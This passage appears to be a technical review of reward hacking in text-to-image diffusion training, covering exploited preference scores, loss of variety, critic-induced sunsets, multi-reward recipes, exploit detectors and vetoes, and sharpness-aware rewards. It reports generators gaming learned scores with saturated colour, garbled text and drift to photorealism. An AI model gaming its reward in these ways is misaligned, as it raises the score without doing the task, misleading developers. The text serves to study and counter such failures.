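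| Reward in training | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.278 | – | 0.469 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.359 | 0.380 | 0.451 | 0.488 |
| Detector | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.469 | 0.494 |
| Fine-tuned VLM | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| HPSv2 and detector | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.516 | 0.523 |

Every reward improved the small model. Training with HPSv2 raised even its realism rating, from 0.36 to 0.45, although that reward tends to produce saturated colour. The model's original pictures were probably poor enough that training could fix more than it damaged. The larger model had less to gain, and HPSv2 made it worse overall, while training with the detector left it unchanged.

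The larger model's result under HPSv2 also depends on the weights. Its aesthetic rating rose from 0.55 to 0.65, while realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 and consistency from 0.43 to 0.42. The overall score falls with WISE's weights, but it would rise slightly, from 0.511 to 0.515, if the three ratings were weighted equally.

Another benchmark, EvalAlign, rates how plausible an image's content is. Training with HPSv2 or the fine-tuned VLM made both sizes of model score slightly lower than the original, while training with the detector made both score slightly higher. Adding ArtifactReward raised the scores in every case. However, both benchmarks use models as judges, and ArtifactReward is itself a VLM, so if VLMs tend to miss a defect, both the reward and the judges could miss it.

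The training reward can't show whether training has helped, because it rises whether or not the images improve. A second automatic score is useful only if it doesn't share the first one's biases. Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and checked the results with PickScore. They found that scaling down the added weights worked better than stopping early or penalising departures from the original model. But both scorers are versions of CLIP trained on preference votes, so this check could miss any bias they have in common.

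*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as a rise in the score while people judge the images to be worse or see undesirable patterns in them. This is the most defensible definition, provided researchers ask people about more than one property. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025), raters found versions of FLUX trained directly on preference rewards less realistic than the original. One such method, DanceGRPO, could improve aesthetic quality but often added excessive gloss and bright outlines. If researchers had asked only which image people preferred, they might have missed the loss of realism, since some people would like the gloss.

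Human judgment sometimes favours the trained model. *Z-Reward* (2026) reports a blind comparison of images from 400 held-out prompts, in which people's judgments confirmed the gains measured by its reward model. This is good evidence that training on a learned score can improve pictures, but only for that reward and up to the point where training stopped. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a project that trained a reward model on about 5 million Arena votes and still added a separate penalty for reward hacking.

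### Loss of variety

Judging pictures one at a time, whether by machine or by eye, can't reveal that they have all become alike. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore and measured the results with several other scores:

| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | LAION predictor | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.72 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Trained without the penalty | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
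| Trained with the penalty | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The model trained without the penalty, shown in the middle row, converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave almost the same picture. Nothing in that row looks wrong, and it has the highest LAION score. The penalty prevented this convergence and lowered PickScore by only 0.1 points.

The sameness can also extend across prompts. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that models trained on preferences can return similar faces, styles, layouts and tones for varied prompts.

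Researchers disagree about why the pictures lose variety. Clark and colleagues, whose models eventually made nearly identical pictures, took this as a sign that the reward was deficient. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that it results from maximising an average score, whatever the reward. Suppose two good pictures of an octopus score 7.0 and 6.9. A generator that makes each half the time averages 6.95, while one that makes only the first averages 7.0. With no penalty, the generator with the highest possible average for a given prompt therefore returns the highest-scoring picture every time, or chooses among several if they tie.

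The proof assumes that the generator can represent any distribution and that training reaches the optimum, so it doesn't show how quickly variety disappears in practice. But it settles part of the disagreement by showing that the generator would end up repeating itself even if the score ranked every picture correctly, because a score for single pictures doesn't measure variety. "Reward hacking" is a slightly misleading name for this, since it can happen without any error in the score's ranking.

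Clark and colleagues tried to preserve variety by randomly switching off up to 95 per cent of the aesthetic scorer during training, but the pictures still lost their variety. The same argument explains why, because, as Jena and colleagues point out, averaging over the random changes gives another fixed score with its own highest-scoring picture.

Clark and colleagues also tried rewarding differences between the pictures in a batch. This increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and could make the pictures overly stylised. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) identifies a general weakness in such schemes: enough extra variety can compensate for a drop in reward. A set of pictures could then score well because one of them is bad in a way that sets it apart from the others.

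### How much variety a given reward costs

To measure the trade-off, Jena and colleagues used the DRaFT method to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL on PickScore and on HPSv2, then generated 50 pictures for each of 40 complex prompts. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, cinematic, dramatic", SDXL trained on PickScore lost the original model's variety of poses and backgrounds.

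FID is a poor way to measure this loss, because it also counts any change of style. Jena and colleagues therefore compared only how widely the two sets of pictures spread in Inception's feature space. They found the variance of each set along its own main directions, $\lambda^{(i)}$, and added up the squared differences:

$$\sum_i \big(\lambda_1^{(i)} - \lambda_2^{(i)}\big)^2$$

If there were only one feature and training shifted its average by 2 without changing its spread, FID would be 4 and this distance would be 0.

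The penalty preserved variety, but its weight was hard to choose. A weight of 10 gave good pictures with SDXL and ruined Stable Diffusion 1.4, which did best at 0.1. Trying each value took 32 hours of GPU time. Jena and colleagues propose a method that needs no further training. The sampler begins with the original model and gradually hands over to the trained one:

$$\gamma_t\, f_{\text{original}} + (1-\gamma_t)\, f_{\text{trained}}$$

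where $f$ is each model's prediction and $\gamma_t$ falls from 1 at the noisiest step to 0 at the last. Because sampling settles the layout before the detail, the pictures keep the original model's varied compositions and gain the trained model's finish. A penalty that applies equally to every step restrains the finish as well.

This gave a better trade-off than the penalty or scaled-down weights for all four combinations of model and reward, though the advantage was smaller with HPSv2. In a study with 36 people and more than 1,500 votes, participants preferred it to ordinary DRaFT for variety and quality, and the pictures matched their prompts just as well. The method assumes that a high-scoring picture lies close to the layout the original model has begun. That is reasonable when the reward mostly changes style, but if a prompt asks for four bicycles and the original model has laid out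 three, improving the later steps won't add the missing one.

The trained models were generally weak at following prompts, and their CLIP scores were consistently lower than the originals'. Training also made pictures more cartoon-like, even when the prompt asked for a photo.

The trade-off between reward and variety depends on the training method, and a better method can give more of both. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) compares PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, with a new method called LOOP, using an aesthetic reward and prompts for four animals. PPO gave the least variety for every animal. LOOP with four samples per prompt reached the highest reward and kept variety high. The test is small, but it shows that some of the loss of variety under PPO was avoidable.

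### Habits learned from a critic

Feedback in words can change a generator's style as well. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, a VLM critic looks at a picture, identifies what is wrong and writes a more explicit prompt. The generator then learns to produce from the user's prompt what it would have produced from the critic's.

The problem is that the critic rewrites the whole scene. When a request for four brown monkeys produces an image with only three, the critic writes a new prompt for four but also adds a mossy log and golden sunset light. Typical prompts grew from 10 words to between 22 and 25, and 59 to 74 per cent of the revisions added a setting or lighting that nobody had requested.

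To measure how much of this the generator picks up, the experimenters told the critic to describe every scene in warm sunset light. They used another VLM to check the generator's new pictures for sunset light, cold light, a vintage film look and plain backgrounds. The instruction hardly affected which errors the critic found. On identical images, the critic with the instruction made the same pass-or-fail decision as the ordinary critic about 99 per cent of the time.

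The experiment compared three ways of learning from the critic. The simplest copies the effect of the full rewrite. A contrast method subtracts the effect of the user's prompt edited to describe the faulty picture ("three brown monkeys"). That removes the error but leaves the log and the sunset. Hindsight Twins, the proposed method, fills the critic's own description in twice, once with "four" and once with "three", and learns only from the difference:

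$$v^* = v(c) + \lambda\, w\,\big[v(r) - v(\tilde r)\big]$$

Here $v$ is the model's predicted direction, $c$ is the user's prompt, $r$ is the corrected description and $\tilde r$ is the same description with the error. The factors $\lambda$ and $w$ set the strength of the correction, which is greatest at the noisy steps. The log and the sunset appear in both descriptions, so their effects largely cancel.

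| Method, with the sunset critic | SD 3.5 Medium: GenEval 2 | SD 3.5 Medium: sunset (%) | Qwen-Image: GenEval 2 | Qwen-Image: sunset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.6 | 2.2 | 31.8 | 1.4 |
| Full rewrite | 19.4 | 82.1 | 31.2 | 87.1 |
| Contrast with user's wording | 16.0 | 99.6 | 37.6 | 98.6 |
| Hindsight Twins | 30.2 | 2.4 | 49.3 | 1.2 |

The most instructive result is Qwen-Image under the contrast method. Its GenEval 2 score rose by nearly 6 points, so a researcher who looked only at that score would have counted the training as a success, even though almost every picture now had a sunset. GenEval 2 checks what the prompt asks for and doesn't penalise lighting that it leaves open. (Qwen-Image trained on the same 800 prompts used for this test, so its gains may be larger than they would be on new ones.)

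Even when the critic was told to add less, under stricter rules for rewriting, the full-rewrite method still produced sunset light in 75.5 per cent of Stable Diffusion's pictures.

A critic told to add sunsets is an extreme case. With the ordinary critic, sunsets remained rare and the backgrounds changed most. The share of Stable Diffusion's pictures with plain backgrounds fell from 62 to 48 per cent under the full-rewrite method. Hindsight Twins instead raised the share to 76 per cent, so it also changed the model's style. Plain backgrounds may make the requested objects easier for the critic to check. The detector reward similarly led Janus-Pro to simpler scenes.

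## Training against several scores at once

Preference scores tend not to penalise missing objects, and checklists don't penalise an ugly sky, so developers often train a generator on several scores at once, hoping that it can't exploit them all. How well this works depends on whether the scores have the same flaws.

In the earlier best-of-16 example, choosing by one noisy score gave an expected quality of 1.25, compared with 1.77 for a perfect score. Averaging four such scores with independent errors would give 1.58. But if the errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.8, averaging four scores would give only 1.30, and adding more would never raise it above 1.32.

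Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a weighted sum of four preference rewards: PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. A VLM then compared the trained model's pictures with the original model's on 1,000 prompts from Arena users, and the trained model won only 38.2 per cent of the time. Training on PickScore alone gave a win rate of 52.2 per cent, while training on HPSv3 or ImageReward alone gave about 33 per cent. Training FLUX.1 [dev] on all four rewards made almost no difference, with a win rate of 51.0 per cent. Ban and colleagues' explanation is that all four rewards favour attractive pictures over accurate ones, so adding them together strengthens the bias.

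Preference rewards don't share every bias. *DiT-Reward* (2026) compares two reward models trained on the same human choices but built on different networks. They changed a generator's images in somewhat different ways, but both eventually led to stiff, front-facing people and objects, invented details and a narrow range of styles.

Adding a different kind of score helps more, as Ban and colleagues found when they paired PickScore with a checklist of about 18 yes/no questions per prompt. The checklist counts questions about a missing object as failures. On FLUX.1 [dev], training on PickScore alone lowered the checklist score by 1.1 per cent, and training on the checklist alone lowered PickScore by 2.5 per cent. Training on both raised the checklist score by 10.5 per cent and PickScore by 3.5 per cent. In a separate study of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, people preferred pictures from the model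 trained on both scores to those from the four-reward model 70.2 per cent of the time, but to those from the original model only 55.9 per cent of the time. Much of its lead over the four-reward model therefore reflects the damage done by the four rewards.

### Three scores for one picture

In October 2026, a team from Arena and the University of California, Los Angeles, published a more elaborate combination in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. The team used DiffusionNFT to train the main generator, FLUX.2 [dev], a flow-matching model from Black Forest Labs with 32 billion parameters.

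Each picture gets up to three scores. The first comes from a preference model that the team trained on about 5 million Arena votes on images from more than 100 generators. The second is the share of items on a faithfulness checklist that the picture passes. The third, the constraint score, comes from another checklist, used to check that the picture contains nothing it shouldn't.

The third score is useful because the first two, preference and faithfulness, don't discourage additions. One prompt specified that children's toys should appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A model trained on those two scores also put a solid wooden horse on the table. An addition like this can make a requested item easier to recognise, so a faithfulness checklist may even encourage it.

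The scores also have different scales, so adding them directly would give more influence to the ones that vary more. Suppose the preference scores in a batch of pictures have a standard deviation of 2 and the faithfulness scores one of 0.1. If a picture is one standard deviation above average on preference and one below on faithfulness, the sum of the two scores is 1.9 above average, and training would reinforce the picture almost as if faithfulness didn't count. The team therefore standardises each score separately, by subtracting its mean in the batch and dividing by its standard deviation, and gives all three standardised scores a weight of 1. For the same picture, preference and faithfulness now add up to $1 - 1 = 0$.

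This step follows *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), where it was developed for language models that train on several rewards, mainly to avoid losing information. Suppose a model writes two answers and two rewards give each answer 0 or 1. If the answers' totals are 0 and 1, standardising the totals within the pair gives −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same result, although the second answer has now earned both rewards. Standardising each reward before adding gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the totals are 0 and 2, so the better answer has a stronger influence on training.

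### When extra objects are welcome

The constraint score would do harm if it applied to every prompt. If someone types "create an image of a country road in an Impressionist style", adding a woman walking along the road or some flowers beside it would be a reasonable artistic choice. But one of the standard constraint questions is whether the picture is free of prominent objects that the prompt didn't request. A generator trained on that question for every prompt would learn to leave them out.

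To avoid this, a language model labels each training prompt in advance as strict, neutral or open. A strict prompt, such as "top down pixel trader space ship with no background", leaves little room for additions, while an open one, such as "cat in red moccasins", invites them. The constraint score counts only for strict prompts, which make up about 31 per cent of the training set. The team's country road prompt isn't strict, so the woman and the flowers aren't penalised.

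Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts to check the classifier, and agreed with it 89.5 per cent of the time on whether a prompt was strict. But the classifier missed 22 of the 122 prompts they considered strict, so a generator can still add things to some pictures without losing points.

### What each score contributed

The team had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare each trained model's pictures with the original FLUX.2 [dev]'s on 1,000 Arena prompts. It judged each pair in both orders, and a split decision counted as half a win. GPT-5.4 served as a second judge. These are the win rates over the original model for training with the Arena preference reward, apart from the second row, which uses no preference reward:

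| Training reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6 | 36.7 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9 | 55.7 |
| Both, with constraints on every prompt | 60.5 | 55.6 |
| Both, with constraints on strict prompts | 64.2 | 56.1 |
| The same, with detectors for known exploits | 63.5 | 56.7 |
| Average of the last two models | 66.0 | 57.2 |

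The first three rows are the study's best evidence that one proxy can offset another's flaws. Training on preference alone brought no overall gain when Gemini was the judge, and it made the pictures less faithful. Training on faithfulness alone washed out detail and sometimes removed the requested style or scenery. Training on both scores produced a model that both judges preferred to the original.

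Adding more scores doesn't guarantee a better model. For comparison, the team also trained FLUX.2 [dev] with the recipe published with DiffusionNFT, which combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, and adds GenEval and a text-reading score at certain stages. This model won only 29.0 per cent of comparisons judged by Gemini, less often than the models trained on either score alone.

The benefit of the intent labels is less certain. Under Gemini, restricting the constraint score to strict prompts raised the win rate by nearly 4 points, but each win rate had a sampling error of about 2.5 points. Under GPT-5.4, the restriction changed the win rate by about half a point. On 791 prompts from a public benchmark, the labels mostly prevented the constraint score from lowering the win rate. The win rate there was 56.3 per cent with the restricted score, 55.6 per cent with no constraint score, and 49.9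 per cent with the score applied to every prompt.

Training the preference model on more votes made its reward more useful. With the same three scores, the win rate was 53.7 per cent with 10,000 votes, 60.7 per cent with 100,000 and 64.2 per cent with the full set.

### Two exploits and a veto

The team then examined 205 failures of the best model trained on the three scores and found two recurring exploits. The model added unrequested garbled text, for example on a napkin. It also drifted towards photorealism when the prompt specified another style. Given a prompt for a picture in the style of the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow, the original model produced a storybook drawing, while the trained one produced something closer to a photograph.

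For the next round of training, the team added a detector for each exploit. The first uses a VLM to check each picture for garbled or needlessly repeated text. The second uses it to compare the picture with the original model's version and pick the more photographic one, because it is hard to tell from one picture how much realism is too much. The second detector applies only when the prompt calls for a non-photographic style. For the Impressionist road, it should flag a photographic look even though the woman and the flowers are fine.

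If a detector finds an exploit, it cancels any credit the picture has earned for preference:

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z,0)$$

Here $z$ is the standardised preference score, and $v$ is 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. When $v$ is 1, a preference score of 1.5 becomes 0, while one of −0.5 stays the same. Passing the detectors adds nothing to the score. A picture with garbled text can still score above average if it does well on the checklists, so the veto weakens the incentive to produce such pictures but doesn't remove it.

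The win rate under Gemini was 63.5 per cent with this one-sided design, but 52.6 per cent when the team instead added the detectors' verdicts to the total as another score. With an added score, a generator can earn points by passing the detectors even if the picture is otherwise poor.

But the detectors didn't raise the overall win rate. The model trained with them did slightly worse under Gemini than the one trained without them, and slightly better under GPT-5.4. The two models also often failed on different prompts. The model trained with detectors clearly lost to the original on 204 prompts and the other on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups.

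The team therefore combined the two models by averaging the small set of added weights, the only weights that training had changed. The final model had a win rate of 66.0 per cent. Averaging two versions saved during a single training run gave 64.4 per cent, which suggests that training the two models on different rewards helped. But the 1.6-point gain is weak evidence, because the team trained each model only once and chose the best of up to five saved versions using the same 1,000 prompts.

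### Testing the models on Arena

The team also entered its models in Arena's text-to-image leaderboard.

| Generator | Original score | Trained score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 1132.8 ± 14 | 1202 ± 13 | 69 |
| Ideogram 4 | 1204 ± 4 | 1224 ± 13 | 20 |

With FLUX.2 [dev]'s 69-point gain, voters would be expected to choose the trained model's picture over the original's 60 per cent of the time. With Ideogram 4's 20-point gain, the figure is 53 per cent. If the errors are independent, the margins of error on these gains are about 19 and 14 points respectively. The improvement in FLUX.2 [dev] is therefore clear, but Ideogram 4's true gain could be as small as 6 points.

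Ideogram 4 is known for drawing text well, but training damaged this ability. To prevent this, the team added a fourth score that measures how accurately the model draws the requested text. The team saw no clear exploits in the trained model, so it didn't use the detectors or merge models.

These votes are stronger evidence than another automatic score. But the preference model was trained on Arena votes, the training prompts came from Arena users, and the final test was on Arena's own site. Some of the gain may therefore reflect the taste of Arena's voters, and other people might like the new pictures less. Most of the researchers also work for the company that runs Arena, but the votes were blind, so this doesn't suggest that anyone skewed the result.

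Two other results suggest that the gain doesn't only reflect Arena voters' preferences. When PickScore, which was trained on votes from a different site, replaced the Arena reward, the final model still won 62.6 per cent of the time with Gemini as the judge. On the 791 outside prompts, the final model won 60.1 per cent of the time. Neither result comes from human voters, and Gemini models also wrote the checklists used in training, so the judge might have some of the same biases as the checklists. An independent human vote on another site would be stronger evidence.

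The automatic judges can disagree about whether training helped. After Ideogram 4 was trained with the Arena preference reward, faithfulness and text accuracy, it won 40.1 per cent of comparisons according to Gemini and 57.9 per cent according to GPT-5.4. When PickScore replaced the Arena reward, the trained model won 52.4 per cent according to Gemini and 45.1 per cent according to GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 doesn't consistently rate trained models higher than Gemini does. A result near 50 per cent from one of these judges is therefore not good evidence of an improvement.

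The detectors cover only exploits somebody has already seen. If a generator learns a third exploit while training with the first two detectors, nothing stops it until someone inspects the new pictures. Adding detectors can make training safer over time, but each round needs another inspection.

### Flattening the reward

Another remedy is meant to make a score harder to exploit even when the exploit isn't known in advance. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to attacks on image classifiers, in which tiny changes to an image change the classifier's answer. They suspect that a reward is least reliable where a small change to the image changes the score a lot.

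Their method, RSA-FT, therefore trains on the lowest score in a small neighbourhood of the picture instead of the score of the picture itself:

$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} r(x+\delta) \;\approx\; r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the pixels and $\rho$ is its maximum size. RSA-FT estimates the minimum by moving the picture one small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If a picture scores well only because of a fragile pattern in its pixels, this step should remove much of that advantage. RSA-FT also makes a similar small change to the generator's weights, and training has to raise the score despite both changes. The reward model needs no retraining.

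While training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, Kim and Sim measured how much the reward fell after such a step. The larger the fall, the lower the pictures scored on PickScore and ImageReward, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. This supports their hypothesis only weakly, because many things change together during training and any of them might explain the correlations.

The method's own results are better evidence. Training with AlignProp, an existing method, raised HPSv2 slightly but lowered PickScore from the original model's 20.55 to 20.21. Adding RSA-FT raised PickScore to 21.53 and HPSv2 much further. The benefit was much smaller on newer generators. On Stable Diffusion 3 trained with ReFL, PickScore was 22.37 without RSA-FT and 22.41 with it, almost the same as the original model's 22.40. Kim and Sim also ran a human study that favoured RSA-FT, but they caution that 17 raters are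 too few for a definite conclusion.

Flattening also helped when training on several scores at once. Adding an aesthetic score to HPSv2 and PickScore lowered ImageReward from 1.217 to 1.192 with DRTune, another training method, but raised it from 1.259 to 1.268 with RSA-FT. ImageReward wasn't used in training, though it shares the other scores' bias towards attractive pictures.

RSA-FT should work best against narrow errors, such as the visible noise pattern that lowered FID in *AdvFD*. It can't correct broad, smooth errors, as in the earlier example where the score was the saturation $s$. The flattened score, which is the lowest score within a distance $\rho$, is then $s-\rho$. This rises as fast as $s$, so training on it would oversaturate the pictures in the same way.

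### A different target for each prompt

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* trains toward a target instead of pushing the scores up indefinitely. It sets a separate target for each prompt, because a good picture for one prompt may score much lower than a good picture for another.

Before training, the original generator makes 50 pictures for each prompt, and four reward models score them. A picture dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The undominated pictures form the Pareto frontier, which serves as the target. A prompt's frontier might include one very attractive picture and another that is less attractive but more accurate.

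During training, the program finds new pictures that the frontier dominates and moves their scores towards it. It pairs these pictures with frontier pictures by optimal transport, which here minimises the total squared distance between the paired lists of scores. The squared distance between scores of (2, 3) and (3, 5), for example, is $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. Pictures therefore tend to move towards nearby compromises on the frontier rather than all towards the same one.

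Every 100 steps, GPT-4o also checks the pictures for signs that one of the four rewards is damaging them. If it finds any, the program removes that reward and returns to an earlier version of the generator. The program removed HPS at step 200 because colours had become too strong and vertical stripes had appeared, and CLIP at step 600 because pictures had become blurry. Training finished with the other two rewards, ICT and HP, and with targets taken from better pictures the generator had made during training.

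The paper's theoretical argument for separate targets is weaker than its results. It attributes reward hacking to methods that minimise a constant minus the weighted sum of scores, because no single constant suits every prompt. But the constant doesn't affect the loss's gradient, so changing it wouldn't change the training. A more likely problem is that this loss keeps falling as the scores rise, whereas a loss based on distance to a frontier reaches its minimum once the scores reach the frontier.

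The main test used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and counted how often the trained model's picture beat the original model's on several scores at once. It scored higher on both ICT and HP for 48.0 per cent of prompts, against 36.2 per cent for the best alternative, and on all four scores for only 17.1 per cent, against 13.7 per cent. Its CLIP score was higher than the original's for only 43.6 per cent of prompts, so the method didn't avoid the trade-off between scores.

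Ten people also compared the pictures. They preferred the new model's pictures 76.3 per cent of the time against the original model's, 79.6 per cent against those of a model trained on a weighted sum of all four scores, but only 61.3 per cent against those of a model trained on HP alone. Training on HP alone also beat every weighted sum on the joint measure for ICT and HP. Some of the gain may therefore come from removing bad rewards rather than from balancing the rewards better. Independent researchers also need to check the choice of good rewards, because some of this study's researchers had created ICT, HP and one of the two datasets used to compare the rewards' accuracy.

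### What the weights decide

A weighted sum lets more of one quality make up for less of another at a fixed rate. In the Arena study, one standard deviation of preference counts as much as one standard deviation of faithfulness. The effect of these equal weights depends on the other pictures in the batch, because their scores help set the standard deviations. Suppose each checklist has 20 questions, so that failing one more lowers the faithfulness score by 0.05. That failure lowers the weighted sum as much as losing a whole standard deviation of preference if the standard deviation of faithfulness is 0.05, but only a quarter as much if it is 0.2.

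The way scores are combined can also change the result, even when the weights stay the same. Ban and colleagues compared standardising PickScore and the checklist separately with adding the raw scores, using equal weights for both methods. Standardising won 51.3 per cent of comparisons overall, but it lost on faithfulness in 57.2 per cent of the comparisons where their program could extract a verdict from the judge's written reasoning. The small overall gain therefore came from better-looking pictures, despite some loss of faithfulness, and whether that is an improvement depends on what the picture is for.

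*POCA* (2026) describes a similar problem in training an image generator to write legible text. The researchers added scores for readable text, CLIP similarity and HPS with equal weight, and the model did well only on HPS. When they instead chose training examples based on which pictures dominated others on these scores, the model reached higher text and CLIP scores.

Developers can't always correct such an imbalance by changing the weights. When Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a language model to solve maths problems in short answers, it learned to be brief much sooner than to be correct. Halving the weight on length barely changed how many answers were too long. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked better. On one set of competition problems, this raised accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, while the share of answers that were too long rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.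 The equivalent for images would be to reward beauty only when the picture shows the number of bicycles the prompt asked for.

Some compromises also never get the highest weighted total, whatever the weights. Suppose one picture scores 1 for beauty and 0 for faithfulness, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.45 on both. If the weights add up to 1, one of the first two pictures always gets at least 0.5, while the third always gets 0.45. The third picture is still on the Pareto frontier, because neither of the others beats it on both scores. Many people would choose it over a beautiful picture of the wrong thing or an accurate but ugly one.

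A frontier includes such options but doesn't show which is best. A shop that needs exactly four bicycles can't use a picture of three, however beautiful, while someone who wants an amusing picture may not mind the missing one. The intent labels in the Arena study help a little, because they change what counts from one prompt to another. But they affect only unrequested additions, so beauty still makes up for a missing bicycle at the same rate for every user.
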